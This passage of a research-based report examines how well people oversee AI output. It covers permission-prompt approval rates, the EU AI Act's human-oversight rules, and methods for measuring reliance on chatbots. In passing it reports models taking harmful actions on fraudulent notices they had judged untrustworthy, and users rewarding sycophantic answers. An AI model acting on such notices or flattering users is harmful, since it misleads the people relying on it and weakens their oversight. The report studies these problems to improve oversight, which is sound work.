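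Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so lack of expertise was probably not the main problem. Most testers may not have read the request, in which case asking them fewer questions might help more than teaching them about computers.

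Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had turned off permission requests at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A company could truthfully say that such a system lets a person approve every action, even if that person has chosen not to see most of the requests.

### Officials and the law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include some used in recruitment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system.

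These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

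Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Banners warning of sycophancy had no detectable effect on how a chatbot influenced people. An official trained on automation bias could still be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause the bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A provider can explain the risk in a manual, but the official's employer decides how much time she has for each case.

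For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to check an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of errors. Two reviewers who each caught that share independently would together catch about 25 percent. Trained reviewers would probably do much better, but a second reviewer would add less if both shared the same bias. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate.

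On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree on a broader principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Control in this sense requires the power to refuse or stop a system, which Article 14 also demands, but legal authority to intervene matters only if the person who has it also finds out when to use it. Anthropic's testers had that power over every command, and most of them approved the dangerous one.

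### Does weak discrimination mean weak oversight?

People are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so it is reasonable to conclude that oversight by non-experts can't work when the reviewer sees only the model's output, has little time and must decide alone. Human review can do harm, as it did in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. It can also create false confidence. The researcher Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

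But overseers can sometimes detect errors that they wouldn't recognise by reading the output. For example, they can run a program against a test that an expert wrote in advance, or ask a pharmacist to check an answer about ibuprofen. The freelancers' research shows that access to outside information isn't enough if people use it to confirm what they have already read. A check is more useful when it is independent of the model and could clearly show that the model is wrong.

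People can also pass the cases they are unsure about to experts, but this works only if their confidence is a good enough guide for the stakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61.3 percent of judgements after a debate were correct. People made only 27.6 percent of judgements with at least 85 percent confidence, and 75 percent of those were correct. An organisation could accept these confident judgements and send the rest to experts. That would save some expert time, but a quarter of the accepted judgements would still be wrong, which would be too many for decisions about medical treatment.

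An official may be able to oversee a system without judging individual answers herself. She could ask experts to check a random sample of 200 decisions. If they found 20 errors, she could estimate the system's error rate at 10 percent, give or take about 4 points, and suspend the system if that was too high. A sample like this is much worse at finding rare failures. If a system made a catastrophic mistake in 1 decision out of 1,000, there would be about an 82 percent chance that the sample contained none. She would need another safeguard for those cases, such as an independent check before any irreversible decision.

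## Which measurements come closer to predicting reliance?

The most direct way to find out how people will rely on a chatbot is to give them some of its right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. This takes participants, time and money for every new model, so researchers have looked for measurements that need fewer resources.

### Relying on a hidden answer

Rel-A.I. (pronounced "rely"), which Rathi and colleagues used to compare languages, is a trivia game that measures how a model's opening words affect reliance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, ran three experiments with it, each with 50 people. A round goes as follows:

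1. The participant sees a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is.
2. She sees the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself.
3. She either relies on the hidden answer or says that she will look it up later.
4. She gains points for relying on a correct answer, loses points for relying on a wrong one, and gets nothing for looking it up.

The phrases came from nine public models and were strong ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") or weak ("It could be"). Each participant played with at least two AI agents that differed in one respect, so the researchers could compare the same person's reliance on each.

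In one experiment, the agents answered questions on different subjects. The table shows how often people relied on them, in percent.

| Wording | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Moderate | 58.5 | 59.8 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Weak | 14.6 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Wording affected reliance most, but people also relied more on moderate and weak phrases when the subject was mathematical. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. The questions also differed between subjects, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap.

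Earlier exchanges also changed how often people relied on the same words. In another experiment, one agent used only strong and moderate phrases, and the other used only moderate and weak ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the less confident agent, perhaps because "I believe it's" sounds fairly sure after repeated uses of "It could be". Yet they rated that agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, versus 3.35), and far fewer wanted to work with it again. An agent's overall rating can therefore be a poor predictor of whether people rely on a particular answer.

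In the third experiment, which tested manner, one agent began half of its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised its perceived warmth by 33 percent and its perceived competence by 8 percent, but reliance by only 1.7 percent. According to the paper's abstract, people rely 30 percent more on models they see as more competent. That figure comes from comparing participants whose opinions of the agent had changed by different amounts, so it doesn't show that a greeting can have such a large effect.

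Rel-A.I. can reveal differences between models that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose models E and F each get 80 of 100 answers right. E uses strong wording every time. F uses strong wording for 80 answers, of which 8 are wrong, and weak wording for the other 20, of which 12 are wrong. If people rely on 95 percent of strongly worded answers and 10 percent of weakly worded ones, roughly as they did in the geography experiment, they will accept 19 of E's 20 wrong answers but only about 9 of F's. They will also accept about 69 of F's correct answers, compared with 76 of E's. Once researchers know how people respond to each phrase, they can make this estimate for a new model without recruiting more participants.

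The estimate assumes that people have only the wording to go on. Participants never saw the answer itself, so they couldn't spot mistakes in it, and they couldn't read an explanation, open a source or ask a follow-up question. Looking up the answer carried no penalty, and their points didn't affect their pay. Zhou and colleagues also left out the plain openings that models normally use, so Rel-A.I. may do little to distinguish one model's everyday answers from another's.

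### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Testing every new model or interface with Rel-A.I. would still require new participants. Wang and Hu tried using language models instead in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026). They gave the models the 90 questions from the subject experiment, along with opening phrases, and had them choose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up. They then compared the results with the 15 human rates in the table above.

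Some models' reliance rates were far from people's. The smallest model never relied on an answer. Another relied on at least 66 percent of the weakly worded answers in every subject, while people relied on 6 to 15 percent. Wang and Hu got better results from a second method, which used the probability a model gave to each option and averaged over both orders of the options. The best model under this method, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Like people, it relied more on strongly worded answers than on weakly worded ones, but the difference was much smaller. It relied on about 43 percent of strongly worded answers and 11 percent of weakly worded ones, while the human averages were 87 and 9 percent.

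Mistral Small poorly predicted how reliance differs between subjects, which a simulation could get right even if it got the overall level wrong. Its predictions of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that two groups of 50 people would differ from each other by about 3.5 points.

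Describing the simulated person, for example as someone who often checks answers, reduced one small model's error on the overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased its error on subject differences from 10.3 to 17.2. A developer who adjusted a simulation until its average was close to the human average could therefore make it worse at comparing conditions.

Simulated users are attractive because they need little computing time. Part of this testing took about seven minutes on one AI chip. Wang and Hu tested no leading model and had only summary figures from 50 people for comparison, so better simulations may be possible. The simulated patients in the medical trial were also poor substitutes for people, but ChatBench's simulated user improved after training on real conversations. A good simulation may therefore need a lot of human data.

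Language models can also rate how trustworthy a text will seem to people. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini estimate how credible an average reader would find news-like claims that it and three other models had written. Two people then rated 180 of the claims. Their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini's scores.

The two people's ratings didn't agree closely either (a correlation of 0.44), but a judge that perfectly captured what those ratings had in common would have reached about 0.78. The comparison used a small model, two raters and no chatbot answers, so other automatic judges may do better.

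An accurate trust judge might still fail to predict behaviour. In another part of the study, five models rated false notices, such as demands for a payment, and then received a user's request to act on them. Depending on the model, they took the harmful action in 27 to 99 percent of cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy. Without the rating step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average. If simulated users behave the same way, researchers will have to simulate the decision itself, and asking about trust first could change that decision.

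### Signals from behaviour

Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded what people did on screen. To look for signs of over-reliance, they cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a program to group similar stretches, and checked whether each group came from people the errors had affected a lot or a little.

The program found 154 groups. The researchers kept the 54 that gave consistent results, and 18 of these were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. In the trip-planning task, people with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the quiz, which involved ranking items by their importance for survival, some people with high over-reliance switched between the chatbot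 and the quiz three or four times in ten seconds. Those with low over-reliance tended to read the chatbot's reply and then finish the ranking on their own.

A company could collect such signals from ordinary use at almost no cost. But the patterns differed between tasks, and some came from very few people (seven, for the rapid switching). The researchers also chose which groups to keep partly by checking them against their test data, so the same data can't show how well the patterns would predict a new person's over-reliance. All participants used the same chatbot, so the study can't show whether the signals would rank different chatbots correctly. Pasting a whole paragraph is also sensible if the paragraph is right.

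A chatbot could instead ask users how much they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 questions. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. They answered each question, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

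Srinivasan and Thomason found that the more people trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer on the next question, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations aren't comparable to the 0.35 for the best questionnaire on AI health advice, because they come from averages of decisions grouped by trust level, which hide most of the variation between individual decisions.

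When doctors trusted the AI more, they also over-relied on it more and under-relied on it less. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. Their trust ratings predicted how much they relied on the AI, but high trust did not mean they relied on it more appropriately.

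The ratings were still useful for deciding how the AI should present its advice. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In those cases, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38 percent. With a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, over-reliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent when trust was high, and under-reliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent when trust was low.

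Few people would rate their trust after every answer in everyday use, so the researchers tried to infer it from information such as the AI's recent record. The best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for identifying moments of low or high trust. Most methods also required information about whether the AI had been right, which is usually unavailable to a chatbot in ordinary use.

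### What preference leaderboards measure

Preference leaderboards rank models by having people choose between them. One of these, HUMAINE, is run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports HUMAINE results for 28 models from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three messages, participants picked a winner or declared a tie overall and on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

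Trust was a tie in 65 percent of comparisons, while the overall result was a tie in only 10 percent. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom raise anything that would test trust. Ties also make the trust ranking expensive. Each comparison took about 15 minutes at £9 an hour, or £2.25 in pay, and only 35 percent produced a winner on trust, so each of those results cost about £6.40.

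Even these verdicts may mostly reflect which model people liked better. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, reports that a single factor explained 65 percent of the variation across the five ratings. One factor similarly dominated the PT-LLM-8 questionnaire.

People prefer useful answers. After adjusting for each model's general strength, Prolific estimates that an answer one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal would win about 56 percent of otherwise even comparisons. A similar increase in sycophancy would win about 53 percent, and a similar improvement in how well an answer's confidence fitted the evidence would win only about 48 percent. People therefore slightly preferred flattery and unjustified confidence. Another language model judged whether answers achieved the user's goal, so a convincing wrong answer could have counted as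 useful.

Even a carefully collected trust rating doesn't measure reliance. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and what the person did with it, and HUMAINE's ratings record neither. Two people might both prefer chatbot B on trust, even if one believes everything it writes and the other checks its answers about medicines.

Seeing two models side by side also gives people a cue that most users lack because they use only one. If the models contradict each other about ibuprofen, the woman with the blood-pressure tablets knows that at least one is wrong.

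The table compares these measurements with a direct trial.

| Measurement | What researchers observe | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rel-A.I. | Whether people rely on a hidden answer | About 50 people per experiment | Shows clear effects of wording, but can't show whether people notice errors |
| Simulated users | A model's choice to rely or look it up | Minutes of computing | Large errors, though nobody tested leading models |
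| On-screen behaviour | Clicks, scrolling and copying | Very little once the software exists | Patterns from 77 people using one chatbot |
| Repeated trust ratings | A score after every answer | Interrupts the user each time | Predict how much people rely, not how appropriately |
| Preference leaderboard | Which of two models people prefer | About £2.25 in pay per comparison | Mostly reflects a general impression |
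| Direct trial | Which right and wrong answers people accept | Highest | Measures appropriate reliance itself |

Rel-A.I. is probably the most promising of the easier measurements for comparing models that express confidence or doubt, because it records decisions, which researchers can combine with each model's error rates. Trust ratings seem more useful for adapting a chatbot to its user than for ranking chatbots.

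### A study of many models

In *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues call on developers to report how well people perform with a model alongside the model's own benchmark scores. They mainly worry that testing AI alone encourages companies to build systems that replace people. The extra results could be useful even to someone who doesn't share that concern, because a model's solo score doesn't measure which of its answers users accept.

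Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Developers would run ordinary benchmarks on every version, use simulated people for early work on collaboration, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue and variety, and would not replace real participants with them.

For a first study, they suggest having programmers fix real problems in open-source software. Some would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and some with an AI that works separately. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would record how many problems each group fixed, how long the work took, and whether programmers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. The study would measure appropriate reliance, but it would have to include many models to show whether trustworthiness scores predict that reliance.

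A study to test this might use 30 models from many developers, since a smaller number could easily miss a real relationship. Researchers would randomly assign 3,000 people, 100 to each model. Everyone would discuss the same 12 questions with their model, on subjects such as medicines, money and law. For each question, participants would accept the model's answer, give a different one or check elsewhere. They would earn a bonus for correct answers, and checking would take time, as it does in real life.

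The researchers would instruct every model to answer the twelve questions in its usual style, giving the same wrong answer to four and the right answer to the other eight. All participants would then see the same errors, so differences in how often they accepted them would have to come from how the models presented their answers. A second group of 3,000 would use the same models without these instructions, to show how many errors people accept when each model makes its own mistakes.

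The main results for each model would be the share of correct answers people accepted, the share of wrong answers they accepted, the gap between the two, and how often people ended with the right answer. With 400 decisions about planted errors per model, the over-reliance rate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, or somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Researchers could work out how trustworthiness scores relate to these results for 20 of the models, then try to predict the results for the other 10. They could test the cheaper measurements and a plain capability score the same way. A measurement that predicted well could replace some of the human testing.

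If each session took 45 minutes, paying 6,000 people at HUMAINE's rate would cost about £40,500 before bonuses and fees. Paying HUMAINE's 23,404 participants for one comparison each would cost about £53,000, so the study would be expensive but feasible.

Planted errors have drawbacks. A model told to give a wrong answer may refuse, contradict itself or argue more persuasively than it would for its own mistakes. People may also be more alert when a third of the answers are wrong than they would be with a good chatbot, and researchers would have to correct every false claim about medicines afterwards. The second group would avoid most of these problems, but the best models might make so few errors that 100 people would encounter hardly any.

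Companies may replace many of the models before the results appear, which is a harder problem than cost. Results for individual models would soon be out of date, but the relationship between scores and reliance might last longer, and researchers could check it on a few new models each year. Testing one more model with planted errors would cost about £675 in pay, which a leading developer could easily afford before a major release. It would be harder to get competing developers to use the same questions and publish results that make their own models look bad.
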